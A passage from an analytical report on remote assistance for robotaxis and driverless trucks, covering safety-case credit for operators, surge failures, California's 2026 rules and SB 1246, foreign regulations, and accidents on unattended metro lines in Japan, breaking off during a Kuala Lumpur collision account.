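A safety case can look far stronger than it is if it ignores a common cause of software and operator failures. Suppose the software fails to clear a traffic lane one time in 100, and operators fail to help one time in 10. If these failures are independent, both happen one time in 1,000. But if half of the software's failures happen during surges in requests, when nobody answers, and operators still fail one time in 10 in the other half, the true figure is 0.01 × 0.55, or 5.5 in 1,000.

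Process engineers call the same problem an alarm flood, in which one disturbance sets off more alarms than an operator can handle. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* treats such floods as a factor in how dependable an operator is. A company could do the same for remote fallback by estimating the failure rate during surges separately and weighting it by the share of dangerous demands that occur in them.

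### Claiming no credit at all

Aurora avoids much of this difficulty by requiring its trucks to stay safe when nobody answers, a requirement Interiano described to Markey. This design gives remote staff no safety credit. If the trucks do meet the requirement, a surge in requests for help causes delays and expense for Aurora but doesn't make its trucks more dangerous.

Zoox takes a similar position on collisions. It told Markey that its robotaxis can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, and that its remote staff don't have to respond in real time to avoid a crash. Embedded Online Conference's *Truths and Myths about Automated Vehicle Safety* supports not relying on remote staff to prevent crashes, because a remote driver would take too long to understand a danger facing a moving car.

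Other companies describe remote help as an added protection. When Waymo's software requests help even though it could confidently proceed, the company calls the request a "helpful safety redundancy". Tesla describes remote driving as a "redundancy measure" for rare cases. Nuro describes several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails, others still prevent harm. It includes the monitoring of remote assistance among its safeguards.

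These descriptions don't necessarily contradict a claim of zero credit. A company can treat operators' help as a bonus if it can show that its cars would be safe enough without them. But it then can't use that help to make up for a weakness elsewhere in the safety case.

Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* raises three problems that can test such a claim: a system might fail to ask for help when it should, be unsafe while it waits, or receive bad advice. Aurora's requirement directly addresses only safety during the wait. If a truck fails to ask for help, its software is driving alone, so the safety case has to show that such failures are rare enough without relying on human help.

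Safety against bad advice requires separate proof, because a vehicle that is safe when no operator answers can still be dangerous when one answers wrongly. Koopman reports in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light in January 2024 after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury. The operator added risk in that case, so the net safety credit for answering such questions could be negative.

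Sometimes a vehicle has a safe place to stop and needs remote help only to continue, so an unanswered request only delays the trip. In other cases it waits because the software can't tell whether going is safe, and the operator's answer determines whether it goes. That answer is part of a safety decision, even if the company gives the operator no safety credit for it.

Koopman considers the safety case for remote assistance "fundamentally broken", because companies deny that their assistants have a safety role while letting them decide questions like whether a shape is a person. The criticism is strongest when assistants interpret a scene, because the software often can't check their answers, as the Austin school bus case showed. It is weaker for a design like Aurora's, in which the truck's software can reject unsafe suggestions, but the company then has to prove that this check works in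 the unusual scenes that trigger requests for help.

### When stopping is not safe

The zero-credit position depends heavily on stopping being safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a minimal risk condition may still be unacceptably risky. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers had a remotely driven car lose its connection on an urban road and brake in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that braking this way could be unsafe.

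Their newer paper identifies a safety gap that can arise during remote help. For example, an automated car might reach roadworks its software can't handle and lose its connection while a remote operator is guiding it through. The software is outside the conditions it was designed for, so it may have no reliable way to stop safely. The car could hit a worker, or brake so hard that someone hits it from behind.

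Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk maneuver by itself, using a dedicated system if necessary. People's safety would then no longer depend on the connection. Aurora's principle is similar, but its example of pulling off the freeway assumes that the truck has somewhere to pull off. To satisfy the principle, the truck must be able to reach safety from anywhere it might be when help fails, including places it entered on an operator's advice.

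Pulling over can cause harm. After a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, it began to pull over with the person trapped underneath. It had sent a crash alert to its remote center but didn't wait for a reply, Koopman writes. Had it waited, an operator might have kept it still, but Koopman also imagines an operator who approves the maneuver without noticing the pedestrian.

Stopped vehicles can also endanger people far away. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented incidents involving automated vehicles. In Austin, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders moved it. About 10 robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly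 blocked a ramp.

The cases in the collection are enough to disprove the general claim that a stationary vehicle is safe. They don't show how often stopping causes harm, because the collection includes only reported incidents and no count of safe stops. Some entries, such as a car driving at night without headlights, aren't about stopping.

Someone therefore has to move vehicles out of dangerous places, and the companies' own tools suggest that remote staff can help. Tesla's remote driving and Waymo's creeping tool are both meant to move a stopped car out of a bad position, and Waymo calls its tool an additional safeguard. If a Motional operator can't solve the problem remotely, the company can send field staff, but the car has to stay put until they arrive.

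The value of such help depends on how much sooner it ends the danger. Suppose a field crew takes 30 minutes to reach a car stopped in a traffic lane, and a remote operator can move it in two. If the operator fails one time in 10, the car stands there for an average of 4.8 minutes, about a sixth of the time without remote help. With the 55% failure rate from the surge example, the average is 17.4 minutes, more than half the time without remote help. In a real surge, the field crew would probably take longer than 30 minutes too.

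If these minutes carry a real risk of injury, an operator who shortens them deserves some credit. A company can still claim zero credit, but then it has to show that leaving the car there for the full 30 minutes is acceptably safe. That may be true on a residential street at night, but it is much less plausible in the middle lane of a freeway or in front of a fire station.

### What auditors have checked

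Waymo (2025) announced in November that it was the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of both its safety case program and its remote assistance program. For the safety case audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, choosing evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. Waymo says the program satisfied an industry best practice and an international standard for building safety cases.

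That is useful evidence that Waymo has an orderly process, but weaker evidence that any particular claim is true. A company can follow a good process and still underestimate how often its operators will fail.

The remote assistance audit, which included the site visit described earlier, also covered cybersecurity. It used SAE International's best practice as its benchmark. That document defines remote assistance, gives examples of what might trigger a request, and makes suggestions about training. An industry consortium wrote it, and Aurora told Markey that it had "led the charge" to create the definitions. Companies with experience of remote assistance are well placed to write the guidance, but they have little reason to include a demanding threshold for passing.

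In its descriptions of the audit, Waymo doesn't mention a test of a request surge, a measured error rate or a check on how much risk the agents remove. The San Francisco blackout came about a month after the announcement. TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's first responder program by then, but there were still long waits on the company's hotline during the blackout.

An assessment under UL 4600 wouldn't necessarily give the public more information. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessment report covers how far a company has met the standard's requirements but not what its safety case contains, and the company doesn't have to publish any technical information from the case.

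Process plants offer a better model for testing people. Bridges and colleagues want each site to keep drill data showing that its workers can complete the required action in the time available. Every operator who might have to respond needs training, including those who cover for illness and holidays. Auditors then check the procedures and results, typically after the first year and every five years from then on. Five years between audits would be far too long for robotaxis, given how fast Waymo's fleet is growing. A new audit should follow any large change in the software, the fleet ratio or the operators' tools.

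It takes a modest number of drills to support a claim that remote operators reduce risk tenfold, meaning that they fail in fewer than 10% of dangerous cases. If they failed in 10%, they would have less than a 5% chance of handling 29 randomly chosen cases without a failure, so 29 successes in a row are reasonable evidence that they fail less often. By the same standard, a hundredfold claim would take 299 successes in a row. The drills should resemble the dangerous situations that operators would really have to handle.

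Even 299 perfect answers on quiet afternoons would be almost no evidence of how well operators handle a surge. To test that, a company could replay the requests from a real blackout to the staff on an ordinary shift, at the rate they originally arrived, and count how many dangerous ones got a correct answer in time. Waymo should already have the recordings from the December 20 blackout.

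## What does the law require of remote operators, and what does it measure?

A lawmaker who wanted remote operators to make a difference could require a test like that replay. Existing laws mostly require things that are easier to check: that a remote operator exists, is qualified, answers within a set time, has certain powers over the vehicle, or covers no more than a set number of vehicles.

### California's rules of April 2026

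California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the nation.

The California DMV's rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Remote assistants can advise a vehicle, revise its goals, or alert its software that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition.

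Remote drivers need a DMV permit, a license they have held for three years, and a nearly clean driving record. Remote assistants need training and certification for each type of request they handle, plus a valid driver's license. The DMV accepts foreign licenses, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so the license rule doesn't stop Waymo from using agents in the Philippines.

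A license is an awkward substitute for a test of judgment. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that a few of Motional's remote operators could not get one because of a physical disability. California's rule would exclude them, even though they may be very good at recognizing an active school bus.

Remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to immobilize a vehicle, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. They must also be able to let emergency officials move it, or make it move as those officials direct. Stopping a car can keep it from driving into a fire scene, but a car that is already blocking a fire engine has to be moved.

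The rules set no ratio of cars to remote assistants and no time limit for answering a car's request. A company must describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants it needs on duty. In its safety case, it must also state response times, what triggers a request, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. The DMV can therefore see whether a control room is thinly staffed, but the rules set no minimum staffing level.

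The rules are stricter about calls from emergency officials. Since July 1, 2026, someone who knows where the company's vehicles are and what they are doing has had to answer these calls within 30 seconds. The limit became binding about six months after the San Francisco blackout.

Officials can also declare an area off limits during an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This could keep a surge in requests from growing, which faster answers alone can't do. But the two-minute limit doesn't include the time the cars take to leave. In the blackout, the worst two hours for the city came after Waymo had begun withdrawing its cars.

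### Which stops California counts

California used to collect reports of disengagements, in which a test vehicle's automated mode was switched off because of a failure or for safety. The new rules replace them with reports of system failures and immobilized vehicles, among other things. The DMV previously learned of immobilized vehicles only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation.

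Each report must give the speed limit, how many minutes the vehicle stood still, and what the company tried before someone drove it. It must also state whether the vehicle blocked emergency responders or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilized at the same time.

The definition of an immobilized vehicle leaves out most of the stops that matter for remote assistance. A vehicle counts only if it stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs either retrieval or a human to drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits in the lane for 40 minutes until a remote assistant answers and then drives itself away doesn't count.

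During the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve the car in only about 4% of the stops Waymo logged. The new reports would have covered roughly those stops and omitted the cars that waited at dark intersections for an agent's answer. Those waiting cars are the ones that additional operators could have helped.

Under this definition, a stop counts if a remote driver moves the stuck car after one minute, but not if a remote assistant takes half an hour to advise another car around the same obstacle. A company that relies on advice will therefore look better in these statistics than one that uses remote driving, even if its cars block traffic for longer.

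### Rules outside the United States

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, comes closest to requiring human judgment. When a driverless vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a maneuver, and send a human technical supervisor enough data to assess the situation. The supervisor must evaluate the maneuver and may approve it only if it wouldn't endanger traffic. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the vehicle, and must contact any passengers when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

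As written, this forbids rubber-stamping. The Act also requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of approved maneuvers, which the federal vehicle authority can request. But a list of approvals doesn't show how many the supervisor should have refused. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification as well as training, which is far more than California requires. The law sets no fixed limit on how many vehicles each supervisor covers.

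Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is watching it in order to intervene immediately, so a company can't make up for weak software with constant remote monitoring. A vehicle with nobody on board responsible for it needs a licensed operator, normally a company, that takes general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. The duty to detect is valuable because it applies even when the car sends no request for help. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

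The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, while member states largely regulate the daily running of fleets. The regulation mentions a "remote intervention operator" only where the manufacturer's safety concept uses one, so a manufacturer whose concept doesn't rely on remote help can get approval without it. Where there is such an operator, they are not allowed to drive the vehicle.

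Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023. It requires a designated supervisor, in the vehicle or at a remote site. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end automated operation immediately if it isn't. This rule prevents a fleet from running unwatched, but it also means a network fault could stop many vehicles at once, as may have happened in Wuhan.

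China has relied most on setting operator-to-vehicle ratios. Its transport ministry set a minimum of one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis in trial guidance from December 2023. Shanghai's newer measures start at one operator per vehicle. The national standard that takes effect in July 2027 adds a requirement for the driving system itself, which must cope when remote assistance fails.

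| | Is a remote operator required? | Main time limit | Vehicles per operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Yes, at least for emergency calls | 30 seconds for emergency officials | No limit |
| Germany | Yes | Some duties "without delay" | No fixed limit |
| Britain | A licensed operator must oversee the trip | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| EU vehicle approval | Only if the safety concept uses one | None | No limit |
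| Japan | Yes, unless a supervisor is on board | Must end operation at once if monitoring fails | No fixed limit |
| Shanghai | Yes | 15 minutes to dispatch someone to a stuck car | One, or three with approval |

None of these requirements sets a minimum for how often operators must catch a wrong proposal.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation that other countries, such as the United States, can build into their own rules.

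The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on July 28 and issued a notice giving governments six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. This timeline is consistent with the January 2027 date an official gave in a CTV News report.

Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after release, and show that the software drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They must also produce a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to a summary of the Global Technical Regulation in *ADS* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

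A remote operator has no obvious role if the software must be able to do all the driving safely, but the UN text still mentions remote functions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a proposal whose submitter counted 19 such mentions in the draft, which defined only "remote termination". The proposal asked regulators to define the different kinds of remote support and state which ones the regulation covers.

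According to draft guidance, the drafting group had not agreed on what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean. A later proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace that passage with a statement that the two terms were never meant to differ. Both would cover cases where the software needs support for "tactical functions" while still performing the entire driving task.

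California's rules count recognizing objects and planning maneuvers as parts of the driving task, and engineers call such decisions tactical. The agent in Austin did one of those parts by telling a Waymo car that it was not facing an active school bus, so it is hard to see how the software was still performing the entire task. A regulator who accepts that it was may never check how good such answers are, because the system supposedly doesn't depend on them.

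The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the World Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. The drafting group's work plan, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original regulations did not address. The parent body wants to extend the group's mandate by three years to address those subjects.

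At the ninth session of the UN working party on automated vehicles, a human-factors group warned regulators not to assume that remote handling is a viable backup when an automated vehicle has problems. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs show that the group also saw a lack of evidence that people could safely operate vehicles remotely on public roads, and that it wanted a separate safety case for each use of remote support. The working party agreed that its experts should consider the matter, and remote assistance was still on the list of future work at its 25th session in May 2026.

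The warning was strongest for remote driving, where a slow connection can cause a crash. It is weaker for a service like Waymo's, whose cars don't rely on remote agents to avoid collisions. But the request for separate safety cases applies to both remote driving and remote advice, since a remote agent's advice can also send a car past a school bus.

### What companies told Congress

The United States has no federal standard for remote operators. Markey investigated what seven companies do without one. All seven withheld data on how often their remote operators receive requests for help, which several called a trade secret.

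That reason has some force, because a rival could use request rates to estimate how mature a company's software is and where it struggles. But it is an argument for delaying or grouping the published figures, or for giving them to a regulator in confidence, rather than for withholding them from everyone. Companies could argue more convincingly that a single total would mislead people, because it mixes possible hazards with questions about litter in the cabin. They could avoid this by reporting the two separately.

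The companies were more open about network delay, though Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. The average one-way delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility and 200 at Nuro. At Motional it was 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats this spread as evidence that each company has set its own safety threshold. That seems right, but the office also acknowledges in its report that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The fastest and slowest average delays differ by a fifth of a second, while a shortage of operators can add many minutes. A federal limit on network delay would be easy to check and would matter for remote driving, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for an available operator.

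Senator Edward J. Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the industry (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). He also promised a bill on operators' location, qualifications and network delay, with "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

That bill is separate from the AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced on January 29, 2026, before the investigation began. The Act would require companies to report miles traveled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Reports of unplanned stoppages could fill the gap in California's definition if they include cars that eventually drive off by themselves, but they wouldn't show whether an operator's answer was right. A later press release, reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), mentions the March report alongside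 the Act and a December 2025 bill that also predates the investigation.

Congress could also weaken the states' rules. Smart Cities Dive reported that a draft House bill would stop states from regulating any automated vehicle that has a safety case on file with NHTSA. If such a bill passed without federal rules on remote operators, a company's own safety case could replace California's requirements on training and emergency calls.

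### The fight over a fixed ratio

California came close to limiting how many cars each remote operator covers. The March 2026 version of SB 1246, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese, required at least one remote operator for every three robotaxis at all times. It also required companies to report monthly counts of remote interventions to the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, which would post them online, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). By the time the bill reached the Assembly, the ratio was one operator for every five robotaxis.

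An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting people and cars, without relying on the company's software logs. The ratio also keeps staff on duty as ordinary requests become rarer, which is when a control room becomes most vulnerable to a surge. At one operator per five cars, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 600 operators, while about 174 were enough to keep waits near zero during the surge in the queue example.

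However, 600 operators would cost about 76 cents a mile at $30 an hour and Waymo's February 2026 mileage, compared with 9 cents for the 70 that Waymo had. Most of the 600 would have very little to do, and idle people tend to lose skill and attention.

The best evidence for a ratio of one operator to five vehicles came from a study by Bogg and Birrell, described in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). They found that people supervised best with five to seven automated vehicles. Supervisors could handle up to nine for a short time before they began to miss things. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for trouble and taking over unnecessarily.

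So the study is evidence against the bill's original ratio of one to three. But it tested people who watched vehicles continuously, which Waymo's agents don't do. The number of cars one person can watch is therefore a poor guide to how many agents Waymo needs, though it would matter a great deal for a company that relies on remote monitoring to catch its software's mistakes.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, argued that lawmakers shouldn't put ratios in a statute and should first see how the 30-second rule worked. The committee agreed, adding that the cars would keep improving and that a ratio based on today's vehicles would lock in the wrong number. In June, the committee recommended striking the ratio.

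Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, made the most precise objection. The bill applied the same ratio to remote drivers and remote assistants, whose jobs are very different, and it ignored performance measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. This is a good argument against a fixed ratio. But all seven companies refused to give Markey their request rates, and regulators can't use performance measures unless companies disclose the data.

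The industry also opposed the bill's performance rules. The March version gave a company 10 minutes to get a technician to the scene after a crash or a first responder's request. Opponents said that some California highways run for more than 60 miles between exits and the average commute in Los Angeles takes almost 32 minutes. The Assembly committee also thought a fixed arrival time was unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable.

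That objection is convincing for field crews, who have to drive through the same traffic as everyone else. It is much weaker for a control room, because the company decides how many people are on duty and how many cars it sends into one district.

### A staffing duty without a number

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a heavily amended SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains no ratio, although the website's summary still describes one.

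A company must have enough staff for remote operators to "immediately respond" to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. It must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it projects in its own planning.

If the DMV enforces this rule literally, companies will have to staff for surges, not just ordinary demand. In the queue example, a company with 70 operators would break the rule within minutes of a blackout, and the one that had cut its staff to 12 would need at least 142 to comply.

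Several features could make it much weaker in practice:

- The law doesn't define "immediately". It is also unclear whether a car's routine question to a remote assistant counts as a call or incident.
- The company itself estimates the largest number of simultaneous sessions, so an optimistic plan lowers the communications capacity it has to secure.
- The duty to respond doesn't apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the vehicles. An earthquake could therefore suspend it just when cars need the most help.
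- Cities can seek penalties of up to $5,000 when a company fails to dispatch a technician, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests one. These penalties don't cover slow answers from remote operators. The DMV has to enforce that duty through permits, and a company can renew its permit only if it certifies that it complies.

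A company can also comply by programming its cars to request help less often. This is an improvement if the software can handle the situation safely. If it can't, the law rewards the company for removing a useful human check, because fewer requests mean fewer chances to answer late.

The law separately requires companies to notify cities of a "fleetwide emergency". The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that an earlier definition could flood officials with notices about a few stalled cars. The final definition covers events that arise from shared software, communications, navigation or operating systems and affect a "substantial number" of vehicles. A company might argue that a power cut doesn't qualify because the fault lies in the electrical grid. A city could reply that the cars stalled because they all ran the same software.

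The bill's opening findings state that people who give vehicles remote input must be in the United States, but its binding text applies this only to remote drivers, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can keep working from there. The monthly counts of remote interventions were also dropped. Companies will instead report on technicians' response times, immobilized vehicles and emergencies, and the DMV will publish quarterly summaries for each company.

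### Measuring the difference an operator makes

An answer-time rule would work better than a ratio only if it covered the right period. Suppose regulators required companies to answer 99% of requests within a minute, measured over a year. The company with 12 operators in the queue example receives about 2.6 million requests a year. If a blackout overwhelmed it for six hours, it would answer about 4,300 requests late. That is less than 0.2% of the year's total, so the company would easily pass even though nearly every car in the blackout had waited far too long.

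A rule based on the worst hour of the year would catch this failure. Regulators could also require companies to pass a surge drill before adding cars to a city, so that the problem can be found before a real blackout. Companies could fairly object if the rule covered disasters that no reasonable control room could handle, so a regulator could specify the surge, for example a power cut affecting a third of the company's cars in its largest city. Each company could then pass by adding staff, keeping fewer cars in one place, or using software that needs less help.

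Measuring response times still wouldn't show whether the answers were good. The agent in Austin answered the car's question, and no rule about response times would have stopped the car from passing the school bus. The licenses, degrees and training certificates that the laws require show only that a person was once qualified. Germany's requirement that supervisors evaluate each maneuver is better in principle, but a supervisor who approves everything can comply on paper until something goes wrong.

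A regulator could measure operators' judgment by requiring tests with planted errors. It could set a minimum share of those errors that operators must catch and a maximum share of good proposals that they may refuse. An independent tester would have to choose the cases, because a company that wrote its own test could make the errors obvious. The results would reveal much less about a company's software than its request rate does, so the trade-secret objection to publishing them would be weaker.

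## Why has control-center fallback lasted on unattended metros?

Railways have relied on control rooms instead of drivers for much longer than robotaxi companies have. In unattended train operation, also called Grade of Automation 4, trains need no staff on board, and people in a control center handle problems the automation can't solve. Kobe's Port Liner, in Japan, has worked this way since 1981.

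At the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 unattended metro lines totaling 1,026 km, according to TMB's *Informe 2018* (2019), which summarizes figures from UITP, the international association of public transport. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives a total of 1,686 km for 2023, about 9% of the world's metro length, with around 50 projects under way that would double that total. The latest figure, from the metro operator RATP Dev, is more than 2,300 km, as reported in Railway PRO's *Study*. These totals are only a rough guide to the growth rate, because 56% of the 2023 total was heavy metro and the other counts may cover a different mix of lines.

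### In the control room

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes the control room of the Kanazawa Seaside Line, a 10.8 km unattended line in Yokohama. One of its three dispatchers watches the power supply and other equipment, and the other two watch all the trains and stations. Their screens show the position of every train and live pictures of every platform. They can open platform gates, make announcements, and order an emergency stop for one train or for all of them.

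The company had about 18 trains of the type it was running, or about nine for each of the two train dispatchers, including trains that were out of service. Counted the same way, Waymo had about 43 cars per agent in February 2026.

Automation handles the routine driving. At a station, trackside equipment sends the train its direction of travel, then the command to leave once the doors and platform gates have closed and the departure time has come. Onboard equipment then controls the train's speed and stops it at the next platform.

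Two other systems prevent collisions. Automatic train protection continuously compares a train's speed with a limit that depends on the track and the position of the train ahead, and brakes the train if it exceeds that limit. Interlocking connects the signals to the track switches, so a train can't get permission to enter a route while the switches are in the wrong position or another train has a conflicting route. A dispatcher who looks away for a minute therefore doesn't put two trains on a collision course.

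People still have to be on site for some work, such as inspecting wheels, treating injuries, leading passengers along the track, and driving a train whose automation has failed. Only three stations on the Yokohama line have staff, so workers have to travel to the others when they are needed there.

### A train stops outside a station

At 10:41 pm on October 7, 2021, a train with 29 passengers left Toneri-koen station on the Nippori-Toneri Liner, an unattended line in Tokyo, as a magnitude 5.9 earthquake struck. Ishida and Ogawa, who both work at the Japan Transport Safety Board, describe its investigation in *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* (2024).

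A dispatcher felt the shaking and pressed a button that held all trains waiting at stations. Moments later the earthquake warning system sounded, and the dispatcher pressed another to stop every moving train. The train from Toneri-koen had been traveling at about 49 km/h. It stopped on a viaduct with its front wheels off the running track, and the derailment injured eight passengers. Seismometers along the line also triggered an automatic power cut.

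The dispatcher then had to find out what condition the train was in. The dispatcher knew that it had stopped but not that it had derailed, and the control office had no cameras inside the cabins. About 10 minutes later, the dispatcher asked the substation staff to restore power, planning to move the train by remote control to a nearby station and let the passengers off there. The plan would have been reasonable for an undamaged train, but on this one, sparks flew from the equipment that collects electric current, and smoke entered the cabins.

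A passenger used the emergency phone to report sparks, smoke and a person bleeding from the head, and asked the dispatcher to move the train to the next station. The report was far more useful than the request, because the train was in no condition to move. Staff who reached it discovered that it had derailed.

On the four-step test, the dispatcher answered quickly both times. The emergency stop was a sound decision, but restoring power failed at the judging step because the dispatcher acted before anyone had checked the train.

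For safety, Ishida and Ogawa recommend keeping the power off after a strong earthquake until staff have inspected the trains and track along the whole section. Dispatchers can then move an undamaged train or have staff lead the passengers off a damaged one.

Waiting for the inspection is risky because passengers in a dark, stuffy train may decide to get out by themselves. UITP lists a 2025 publication on this problem, *Spontaneous Evacuation in GOA4 Lines*. A dispatcher who restores power without knowing where the passengers are could electrocute someone. Cameras in the cabins, which Ishida and Ogawa also want, would help the dispatcher locate passengers and would show who was hurt.

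They recommend removing the dispatcher from the emergency stop. At 49 km/h a train covers almost 14 meters a second, so an automatic stop triggered by the earthquake warning would save a useful distance. A person is better suited to the slower decision of when to restore power, provided someone has inspected the train.

Local politicians wanted more staff. Japan Press Weekly (2021) reported that the Japanese Communist Party's members of Tokyo's assembly complained that the line had no drivers or station staff, so injured passengers could not get proper first aid. The paper belongs to the same party, but the complaint about first aid is reasonable, because a dispatcher who sees a bleeding passenger on camera still needs someone on site to treat them.

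The investigators sent their recommendations to the city in February 2023. In May 2025, more than three and a half years after the derailment, the city submitted its plan for carrying them out, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Submitted Nippori-Toneri Liner implementation plan* (2025).

### When the automation failed: Osaka and Yokohama

Osaka's New Tram had been running without staff on board for about two years when, on October 5, 1993, a train failed to brake at the Suminoekoen terminus. The accident injured more than 200 people, according to a JAPAN Forward article republished by grape Japan. In an interim report a month later, the transport ministry blamed a bad connection in a relay circuit, which had blocked the brake command. So the automation had failed, and there is no indication that the control center or manual driving contributed. Service resumed that November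 with a driver on every train, and the line did not return to unattended operation until February 2000.

The Yokohama accident of June 1, 2019, was also a failure of the automation, and investigators have explained it in much more detail. A train at the Shin-Sugita terminus had to reverse direction to leave. Separate cables carried the commands for outbound and inbound travel. The outbound cable had rubbed against a steel edge until its insulation wore through and it broke.

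Because neither cable was live, the motor controller used the last direction in its memory, which was inbound. The station equipment confirmed the train's direction through a different circuit, which was working normally, so it sent the command to depart. The train accelerated toward the end of the track and had no function that could detect this kind of backward running.

The train hit the buffer eight seconds after it started moving, at about 25 km/h. The buffer was built for impacts of up to 10 km/h, and a train at 25 km/h has more than six times as much energy as one at 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

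The dispatchers had received no alarm. They first saw that the emergency brake had come on, then heard from a passenger and station staff that people were hurt. Myanmar Digital News, carrying a report from the Japanese broadcaster NHK, also says the three people on duty noticed a problem only after the collision. They checked the platform cameras and stopped every other train on the line.

More dispatchers would not have prevented the crash, because eight seconds is too short for someone watching several trains to notice the movement, understand it and react. But the train's event recorder showed that the direction cable had broken on an earlier trip, at least half an hour before the crash. An alarm for that fault could have given the dispatchers plenty of time to take the train out of service.

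A critic quoted by grape Japan argued that a driver on board would have stopped the train, which seems likely. The train traveled roughly 24 meters, accelerating at an average of about 0.87 meters per second squared. If its brakes could slow it at 1 meter per second squared, a driver who braked within five seconds would have stopped it short of the buffer. Someone on board would feel the train set off the wrong way, whereas a dispatcher would have to notice it on a screen. The accident is therefore good evidence that a control room can't replace everything a driver does.

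Help came quickly because Shin-Sugita station has staff. They boarded the train about three minutes after the crash, an ambulance crew arrived after 15 minutes, and all the injured were out after 41. But there were too few staff to record who was hurt and where they went. The company later made cards that injured passengers could use to contact it.

The main fixes were technical. The motors now run only when one of the direction cables is live, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both are dead. The station equipment now checks the cables that actually control the motors. Drivers ran the trains until the company had made these changes. Ministry staff attended tests for the return to automatic operation in late August.

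By July 19, a study group set up by Japan's transport ministry (2019) had confirmed that trains on other unattended lines would not move if the same cable broke. Other companies already used similar protections, so Yokohama's designers could have learned of them before the accident. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the train's designers had not studied carefully enough what changes when no staff are on board.

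### When people took over: Kuala Lumpur

The collision on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line on May 24, 2021, began with two faults that hurt nobody. At about 6:42 pm, the main onboard communication unit of Train 40 failed and a standby unit took over, according to WapCar. The control center had the passengers get off and began sending the train to the depot by remote control. At 8:13 pm the standby unit failed too, and the empty train stopped in a tunnel.

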